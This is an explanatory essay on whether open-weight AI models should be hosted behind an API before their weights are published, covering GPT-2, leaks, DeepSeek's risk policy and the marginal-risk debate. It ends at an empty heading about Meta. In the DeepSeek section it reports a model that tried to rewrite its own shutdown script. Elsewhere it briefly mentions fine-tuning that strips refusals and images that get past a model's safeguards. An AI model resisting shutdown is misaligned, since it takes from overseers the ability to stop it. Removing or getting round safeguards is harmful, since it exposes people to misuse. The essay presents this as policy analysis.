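# Should open-weight AI models be released in stages, with API access before weights?

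## What staged release is, and the first attempts at it

Staged release means widening access to an AI model in steps, with time between the steps to study the effects. In the debate over open-weight models, it usually means that a developer first offers a model over the internet from its own servers and only later, if at all, publishes the files that let anyone run it. The order matters because nobody can recall the files once they are published.

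Those files contain the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the weights are those numbers. During training, a program feeds the network text, has it guess the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each guess. Training is expensive, and the weights hold almost everything it produces; the code that runs them is short and often public. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code.

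The alternative is hosted access. The weights stay on a server, and people use the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can log requests, limit their number, refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model at short notice.

The developer loses that control once others download the weights. Even if it deletes the original, copies remain on machines it doesn't know about. People who hold copies can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, often on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn a general model into a medical question-answerer, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In a comment to a US government inquiry into open weights, OpenAI (2024) noted that a malicious user who holds the weights can often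 remove a developer's safeguards. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publication can release a corrected version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

The proposal is therefore that a developer first offers hosted access, then reviews what use and testing have turned up, and then decides whether to publish the weights. Withholding them has to remain possible. If the developer has already decided to publish, the hosted period is a preview, which may give other people time to prepare but cannot prevent the release. Developers often leave unclear whether they have already decided. In July 2026, for example, the start-up Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, at once and previewed a lighter one, Inkling-Small, whose weights were to follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*.

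### Degrees of access

There are several arrangements between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted them into six levels. Irene Solaiman had worked on OpenAI's first staged release and by then was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
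|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer announces | Everything | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More at each step | The pace, and whatever it has not yet released | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter a request and look at the output | The interface, the filters and who gets in | Midjourney |
| API | Build software on the model, test it systematically, sometimes fine-tune it | Logs, request limits and individual accounts | GPT-3 |
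| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the weights on their own hardware | The licence, and any parts it withholds, such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, and also examine or reuse the training data and code | Almost nothing | BLOOM |

With each step down the table, outside researchers learn more and the developer can prevent less. For the question of weights, the hosted and API levels count as one, since both keep the model on a server. The staged level differs from the others because it describes moving through them; Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today. She gives no standard length for the stages, but says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

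Gating limits access to approved applicants, and it can apply to a hosted model or to a download. It works far better for hosted models, where the developer can revoke access. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical barrier because the developer cannot see whether an approved user passes the files on. She thinks they still make sharing harder, though.

Later frameworks broke the single scale into parts and rated weights, data, code and documentation separately. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) review these frameworks in *Beyond Release* and object that nearly all of them cover only what a developer makes available. Whether people can use a released model also depends on resources, technical usability and how useful the released parts are. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running even a compressed version locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors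 at about $25,000 each. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, ran on a personal computer. A simple chat page can let far more people use a closed model, including malicious ones with little computing skill. So most people may well first use a model during the hosted stage of a staged release, and that stage carries its own risks.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a few lines of text for a page or more in plausible prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version and kept the full one back. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, and first used the phrase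 "staged release" in an update in May.

The versions differed in their number of parameters, another word for weights. OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. (Its early documents give the first three as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI thus staged the release by model size. At each step it published downloadable weights, and experience with a smaller model served as evidence about the next larger one. Four universities and institutes got early access to the larger versions. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says that partners either signed a legal agreement and received the model or used a secure interface that returned samples of its text. The agreement barred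 commercial use and sharing with third parties. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. OpenAI did not offer the general public a hosted version of the full model, so GPT-2 is at best a partial precedent for releasing an API before weights.

Fear of misuse was only one motive for withholding the model. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport and being startled by the quality. The same employee described withholding the model as partly symbolic, reasoning that if researchers did not begin to change their publishing habits while the stakes looked laughable, they would not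 be ready when the stakes were high.

### What the nine months produced

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little grasp of machine learning, which had faded by mid-May. It found no working malicious code and no significant misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring would miss state agencies and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The monitoring therefore gives decent evidence about spammers and trolls but almost none about the actors with the most resources.

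Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had three versions of GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story, picked the three or four most readable of each version's 20 attempts, and asked people to judge them. People found the texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real *Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale. OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest as a reason to publish the full model.

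That is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. The argument is reasonable, but in a staged release each version lowers the marginal risk of the next, which makes the next one easier to justify. The full model looked safe to publish partly because a slightly weaker version was already public.

OpenAI also trained a detector that identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, most of the posts a detector flags can be human-written if synthetic text is rare. Suppose 1% of posts on a website are synthetic and the detector errs on 5% of both synthetic and human posts. In 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. OpenAI had estimated in August that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and it recommended combining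 detection with human judgment and data about accounts and timing.

The least reassuring result came from terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and obtained text that mostly kept to the ideology of its source. They then tried to detect this text with Grover, a model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and recognise fake news. Fine-tuning sharply reduced Grover's detection rate. However, Grover almost never mislabelled human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion. The researchers could not have run this experiment through an interface that only returned samples, because fine-tuning requires either the weights or a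 service that trains the model for the user.

### Objections from researchers

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the staged release of GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, with researchers saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Journalists got to try the full model before most scientists did, which made the reaction worse. Shevlane points out that any laboratory in this position faces a difficulty, because claiming that a model is dangerously new also means claiming credit for a breakthrough.

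In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pointed to social media, saying its designers had not considered what their products might do to public debate. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to set them.

Hugh Zhang of Stanford made a more substantial complaint, about science, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that researchers must be able to check extraordinary claims, and that AI had advanced quickly because people could build on each other's work at once. He also thought publicity was the better defence against deceptive technology, as it had been with Photoshop, because people who know that pictures can be faked are harder to fool. He would still have accepted a short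 delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, said the policy would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little against malicious copying. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied for OpenAI that they were not confident good uses would outweigh bad ones, and that they were considering access for vetted partners. OpenAI later gave that access to only four groups. Everyone else in the field had to wait along with the general public, which seems a real drawback for safety research.

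OpenAI conceded in its first announcement of GPT-2 that others could reproduce the model. It claimed only that its policy would limit how many could do so at first and would buy time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them cooperated. Hugging Face held back its own large version until OpenAI released one, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same, though it said it thought the risk was overrated. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, his copy turned out weaker than he had believed, and he decided not to publish it after talks with OpenAI and other researchers. He told Shevlane he was persuaded by the thought that he might become the famous first case of someone breaking a norm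 of caution.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version and more than two months before it released the full one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted the public code of Grover, rebuilt the training data from web pages linked on Reddit, and needed about $50,000 worth of computing for a training run. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they offered this as proof that an overwhelming number of people could do the same. They also argued that large models were the best tools for spotting machine-written text, so withholding them made it harder to defend against such text. Google supplied the computing for free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted projects that showed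 off its chips, which suggests how easily commercial interest can undercut another laboratory's restraint. The students' dataset still drew close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Shevlane judges the release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2. Students with free computing and no special training ended that delay by publishing such a model. One of his OpenAI interviewees admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to publish in November. The nine months therefore didn't test whether OpenAI would have kept withholding a model because of bad findings.

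### Two leaks

A developer can also lose control of a model through a leak, without any rival rebuilding it. Stability AI's release plan for its image generator Stable Diffusion was closer than GPT-2's to the order now under discussion, with a hosted version first and the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began in 2022. The company already planned to publish them, so the leak only brought the date forward. If it had been waiting for the result of a review, the weights would have been out before the review could affect the decision.

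In February 2023 Meta, which later made open publication its policy, offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan, and after that anyone could have the weights. Gated release of this kind relies on the discretion of every approved recipient. A period of API-only access calls for different precautions, because it relies on the security of the developer's own servers and on the few people with access to the files.

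### GPT-3

When OpenAI finished GPT-3 in 2020, it reversed its approach from the year before and put the model behind an API without first publishing the weights of any smaller version. OpenAI has said that selling access would help pay for its research, and that an API "feels inherently safer" because the company can adjust access if harmful uses appear. The model's scale also helped, because GPT-3 cost about ten times as much to train as GPT-2, Shevlane notes, so a pair of students with donated computing could not quickly release a copy.

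Solaiman found that limited access became more common for language models after GPT-2, and that models with more than about six billion parameters tended to stay closed, especially at large companies. In 2020 OpenAI wrote about broadening access to GPT-3 over time. It admitted more users to the API but never released the weights. It later published the weights of other systems, including the speech recogniser Whisper and, in 2025, the gpt-oss language models.

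## The case for hosted access before weights

A developer cannot take back weights once it publishes them, so supporters of a hosted period want it to gather as much evidence as it can beforehand. Tests before release miss problems, and some dangers may appear only once people use the model. Supporters therefore argue that the developer should first host the model, so that it can monitor use and stop it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

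Anthony Barrett, who works on standards for managing AI risk, made this argument in 2024 to the same US government inquiry that OpenAI answered. He asked that developers hold back a model's weights until a period of structured access has passed without substantial harm. Structured access means letting people use a model through controlled channels, such as an API, without giving them the weights. His condition depends on how well developers monitor for harm, since a developer that doesn't look for it is unlikely to find any.

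### What a hosted period could add

Testers have limited time and can only look for dangers they have thought of. Hugging Face told the same inquiry that nobody can fully map the risks of such models at any given time. Users also extend what a model can do by connecting it to search engines, letting it run code and having it retry a failed task many times. A model that looked harmless in a plain question-and-answer test may be much more capable with that help. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can observe some of this and slow it down by limiting requests.

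The developer's control over a hosted model has limits too. Hugging Face pointed out that users can easily get around blocks, and that filters sometimes shut out good-faith researchers. Developers can still withdraw a hosted model, but Hugging Face noted that they may hesitate if customers have built it into their products.

Hugging Face also listed conditions under which open weights can be riskier than an API. Misuse must require fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer, software must be able to recognise malicious output, and the safeguards must withstand simple tricks. The second condition is hard to meet in computer security, where the same code can belong to an attack or to a legitimate program. If an API's filters can't tell the two apart, hosting provides less protection than it seems to.

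A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious danger that testing missed, d the chance that the hosted period reveals it, s the share of the harm that withholding the weights would then prevent, and H the size of that harm. On average, the hosted period prevents harm equal to

p × d × s × H

and it is worth having if this exceeds the cost of the delay. With made-up values of 2% for p, 25% for d and 50% for s, the product is 0.25% of H. The harm would then have to be more than 400 times as large as the cost of waiting. Someone worried about engineered pandemics will accept that readily, while someone worried about spam probably won't. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, s is close to zero and the delay achieves almost nothing.

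### The research behind the proposal

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane proposed that developers let people interact with AI systems at arm's length, so that people could use a system's safe abilities while the developer restricted harmful uses and prevented copying or modification. Under this approach, the weights can stay on the server permanently. Barrett proposes using structured access as a trial period before any release of the weights.

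In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, applied similar reasoning to the strongest models. They accepted that openness had served software and AI research well. But they expected the risks of publishing some future models to outweigh the benefits, and they argued that developers should not publish those models, at least at first. They also doubted that the usual defence of open-source software applies to AI, because maintainers can usually repair a flaw that outsiders find in ordinary software, while nobody may know how to remove one from an AI model. They suggested that developers pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, including staged release and deeper access for researchers and auditors. They thought some withheld models might become safe to publish later,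 as society's defences improved.

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. In its 2023 guidance on deploying models, it advised developers of the most advanced models to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider open publication once they were confident they were managing the risks. The guidance is voluntary.

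None of these schemes settles who should get early access. OpenAI chose its four GPT-2 partners itself. Researchers at Stanford University proposed that a neutral board decide instead, which would make it harder for a developer to admit only friendly examiners. According to Hugging Face, calls for such boards had gone unanswered by 2024.

### Staging as a route to open weights

Many supporters of staging want developers to publish the weights eventually. In its comment, Hugging Face treated staged and gated release as options for developers. Its platform supports gated downloads, and developers can have researchers sign an agreement not to share the weights. Hugging Face also suggested that an independent organisation could grant access for specific research projects. After a model is published, the platform can add a warning, gate the model or remove it. These steps do not affect copies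 already downloaded, but they make the model harder to find.

The company recommended starting with voluntary reports, in which developers would state which repeatable tests they had run. It did not ask the government to make staging compulsory, and it warned against a single hard threshold, such as one based on the amount of computing used in training.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes a more detailed plan. A release might begin with API access for a limited group and then widen to the public, with the company monitoring use. After that, and before publishing the weights, the company can offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. Fine-tuning carries a higher risk of misuse than a plain API, but the company can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines would also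 let vetted safety researchers examine a model's internals, because researchers who studied open weights directly discovered how easily people can remove a model's refusals.

Each step should widen access only when the evidence supports it, and Thinking Machines says the sequence does not automatically end in publishing the weights. It can also reconsider a model it has held back, since better defences may make the same weights less dangerous.

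The hosted period also gives defenders time to prepare, a benefit that the calculation above leaves out and that remains even if monitoring reveals nothing. People who find a software flaw often tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. Thinking Machines compares this with Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences. Such a head start is useful even when the developer has already decided to publish the weights, provided that defenders use it.

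Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models, but that each time access widens, more people who might misuse them get in. The stages also have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from a model that others have overtaken. The company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what would make it stop. It published Inkling's weights at once because it judged that they added no material risk to that of existing open models, so that release did not test the plan.

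### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes most of its models under the permissive MIT licence, released a summary of a new risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but attached conditions. It evaluates downloadable weights separately from its website and API, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that each channel needs its own approval, so approval to host a model does not cover releasing its weights.

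DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. Cheng Qian (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that for each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek thus distinguishes a model that can deceive people but rarely does from one that often does. This distinction is less reassuring for published weights, because anyone who has them can train the model to behave differently.

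DeepSeek must also test every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its servers, since those filters do not come with a download. In November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model that had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. ChinaTechNews gives the rate of such attempts as 40% without the filters and 12% with them. Even without the filters, a model still has the refusals it learned in training, which a malicious user can also remove.

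To decide how strict to be, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading models offered only through controlled access. It makes the comparison separately in each risk area and ignores overall rankings, so the same model could fall into the lowest tier for biology and a higher one for cyberattacks.

| Tier in a given risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
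|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

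DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to check how close the remaining risk comes to levels it considers unacceptable. It bases these limits on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

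The tiers depend on what other developers do. If a rival publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's model can drop from L2 to L1, and the extra conditions lapse even though the model hasn't changed. That makes sense if only marginal risk matters, but it also allows the gradual slide seen with GPT-2. Cheng reports that DeepSeek's evaluators must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, so the company may have seen the problem.

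The policy sets conditions but no waiting period. In the second tier, DeepSeek must consider a staged release but may decide against one. If a model met the conditions, the company could publish the weights on the day it opened the API. The policy is quite different from Barrett's proposal because DeepSeek relies mainly on testing, while Barrett also wants a period of actual use.

DeepSeek's policy is weakest on enforcement. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but no outsider can block a release. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, but it only has to record the safety margin internally, so outsiders may never see the reasoning behind the most consequential decisions. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in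 *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy's status is also uncertain. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December.

Guancha also mentions that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks. If these measures work, they have an advantage over server filters because the change is in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it.

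### Keeping the most capable weights closed

Other supporters of hosted access doubt that developers should ever publish the weights of the most capable models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he was concerned about the control a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. He was fairly comfortable with the open models of the time but worried about what later ones would be able to do. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a hosted service.

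On this view, even a clean hosted period may not be enough. The record covers a few months of use with the tools available at the time, but published weights remain available for years while people find better ways to fine-tune them and build software around them. A model that nobody could turn into a weapon during its hosted period might become more dangerous later. The same reasoning could justify withholding almost any capable model forever, so its proponents need to say which abilities are dangerous enough to warrant that.

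Some people who take the risks seriously also have doubts about staging. A developer needs staging less if its tests reveal a model's dangerous abilities, it leaves a margin for error, its safeguards resist manipulation, and it monitors both requests and fine-tuning data. Staging also matters less when a new model is only slightly better than those already available. It becomes more valuable when developers handle these precautions badly, or when a small gain in ability could make a catastrophe possible.

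This argument is good for models that stay on a server but weaker for open weights, because monitoring ends once the weights are published and users can remove the safeguards. Only the testing and the margin for error still apply, and a developer that is unsure of its tests has more reason to wait before publishing weights than before opening an API.

### Commercial self-interest

Critics suspect, with some reason, that companies favour hosted access because they sell it. During the hosted period, only the developer and its partners can sell access to the model. Once the weights are released under a permissive licence, any cloud company can offer the same model at a lower price. Revenue was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for the GPT-3 API. Thinking Machines recommends hosted fine-tuning as a stage before publication, and it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. Anthropic's business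 depends on keeping its weights closed.

Supporters of a delay reply that a commercial motive does not make an argument wrong. Published weights cannot be recalled, no matter who points this out, and some of the people who want a delay, including Barrett, have no model to sell. DeepSeek built its reputation on giving its weights away and has still accepted limits on doing so. Some companies also have a commercial interest in open release. Hugging Face's platform depends on people sharing models, and Google donated the computing for the students' copy of GPT-2 partly to show off its chips.

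Self-interest is a better reason to distrust a developer's judgment about when to end the hosted period. A company that has set neither a date nor any criteria can prolong a profitable delay indefinitely and describe the delay as caution. It could guard against this by stating in advance what findings would stop publication and naming a date on which it will either publish the weights or explain why not. In 2019, Hugh Zhang asked OpenAI for such a date. Neither Thinking Machines' plan nor DeepSeek's policy includes one.

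## The case for publishing weights without a required delay

Many people who oppose a required delay still want developers to test a model before publishing its weights, but they object to a rule that would make every developer host the model for a while first. The Partnership on AI, for example, recommends staged rollouts for the most advanced models in its guidance, but in March 2024 it signed a letter to the US commerce secretary warning against broad limits on open weights. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, drafted that letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024).

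### Marginal risk

The signers asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, and conceded that openness can sometimes make matters worse. They relied on a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which had turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step test based on how computer-security experts analyse threats. AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, show how the test works.

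| Step | What the analyst has to establish | For AI-written phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Unskilled fraudsters have a model write emails tailored to each victim |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models | How often people already fall for such emails |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Filters in email services and operating systems |
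| 4. Marginal risk | What open weights add, given steps 2 and 3 | Whether emails from an open model get past the filters more often than emails from a person or a hosted model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt | Whether AI-based filters can catch what the old ones miss |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | For instance, that writing the emails is the costly part of the fraud |

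Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to a 2023 study of phishing by Hazell. They found that the study described the threat clearly but only partly covered existing harm and possible new defences. It offered little on how well current filters work and no evidence that open models help fraudsters get past them. If filters stop fraudulent emails whoever wrote them, open weights add little risk. Keeping the model behind an API wouldn't prevent much phishing either, because the provider can't tell a fraudster's request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice from an accountant's.

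Of the seven studies of misuse that Kapoor and colleagues examined, six left out part of the analysis needed to show that open weights add risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the six wrong, but those studies alone don't show an added risk. The same analysis doesn't always favour release. In their own trial analyses, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or phone.

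These results are from February 2024, and the result for software flaws depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption is much harder to accept now that Anthropic has reported finding thousands of flaws with Claude Mythos Preview.

A more general difficulty is that most research examines models already released, which provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what a future model will add. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the inquiry that Barrett, OpenAI and Hugging Face responded to, noted this in the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report. If a new model only matches what people can already download, its marginal risk is probably low. But there is no such baseline for the first open model to surpass everything available, including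 closed models. NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of, since its first step is to name a threat. Barrett's hosted trial period is partly meant to reveal such dangers. So although a low score on the test is a reason to expect little from a trial period, the period could still reveal one. The test also provides no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risks, so even a complete analysis would not settle whether to publish.

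### Research that needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, by CSET researchers Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families and found 258 that needed the weights in some way. It compared these with 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted the uses into eight kinds.

| Use | What researchers do | Do they need the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
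|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt the model to a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Study the model's internal workings | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Make the model smaller or cheaper to run | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Alter the model in other ways | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Expand its general knowledge with large amounts of text | Yes | About 8% |
| Combination | Merge models, or link text and images | Yes | About 8% |
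| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on different machines | Yes | About 1% |
| Prompting | Enter requests and study the answers | No | Left out of the sample |

(Many papers did several of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing with them except prompting. Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, but its scientific value is limited because they reveal little about how the training works. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so their percentages do not show how much AI research as a whole depends on weights.

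Some safety research requires access to model weights. One team designed images that could control a model's output more than 80% of the time, including by getting past its safeguards. Another found that small edits to a single layer could make a model give harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them.

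EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains language models and publishes them for research, told NTIA that open weights let far more people work on safety than the few at company laboratories. NTIA quotes this comment in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, another chapter of its report. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of the submissions, *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI also thought restrictions had serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. Mozilla made a similar case through the joint letter, whose signers argued that safety testing often relies on open models and that auditors can test a model more thoroughly when they can see its internals.

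A delay would only postpone this research, though. Papers on GPT-2 make up 49 of the 258, and scientists were still using the model years after its release, so a few months' wait at the start would have made little difference to most of them. Most of the models in the sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can run on one graphics processor or a small group of them. A delay that applied only to the most capable models would not affect most of this work. Miller and colleagues also think that companies could offer researchers much more through an API but have little incentive to, because they want to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

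The research argument is stronger for safety work on the newest models. Outsiders would lack the weights during the months when the developer was deciding whether to publish them. Vetted access could solve this if developers granted it widely, but OpenAI had only four partners for GPT-2, which is not an encouraging precedent.

### Who controls access

While a model is available only through an API, its developer decides who may use it and for what. Kapoor and colleagues object that this lets one company set the limits of acceptable behaviour for everyone who depends on its model, whereas people with the weights can set their own. Few can afford to train a model themselves. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices.

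The joint letter's signers, including the Open Source Initiative, argued that a licensing system for weights could disproportionately harm small firms. The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, described in its own submission its work on a definition of open-source AI. Any rule that treats open-source models differently would need such a definition.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies that want protection from competition. The firm also has an interest in the debate because it invests in start-ups that develop open-source AI, as it disclosed in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025).

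Events in 2026 strengthened this argument by showing that governments, as well as companies, can decide who uses a hosted model. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called chaotic. Foreign customers who had built products on Fable 5 had no copy of the model to fall back on. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

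In July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warning that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The companies acknowledged the risks of publishing weights but argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

All this is a good argument against keeping weights closed forever, but a weaker one against a fixed delay, since a three-month wait for the weights delays a start-up's independence by only three months. Immediate publication also leaves a lot of power with the developer, which still chooses which models to publish and under what licence. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open models are unlikely to reduce the concentration of the chip and computing industries, on which everyone who runs a model depends.

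### Competition between countries

Users who can't download one country's model may choose another country's. NTIA listed this as a drawback of restrictions, which could also drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. It added that if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

The companies that signed the July letter also warned that premature restrictions could push innovation overseas. They published it four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that American developers were already thought to be behind Chinese ones in competitive open models, and that some businesses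 with rising AI bills were turning to free models from China.

However, American developers fell behind without any rule requiring them to delay. Several of the companies best placed to publish strong models preferred to sell access to them. Rejecting a required delay will therefore not close the gap, though imposing one might widen it. Foreign customers could still use the API during a hosted period, as long as the government let them. The customers most likely to leave are those who need to run a model on their own machines, such as hospitals with confidential records.

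Published weights also help competitors. Chinese developers can download an American model as soon as anyone else can, and NTIA listed one advantage of restrictions as making it potentially harder for "countries of concern" to build on American work. Anyone who opposes a delay on national grounds therefore has to show that the benefit of gaining users outweighs the help given to rivals.

### Meta's change of course

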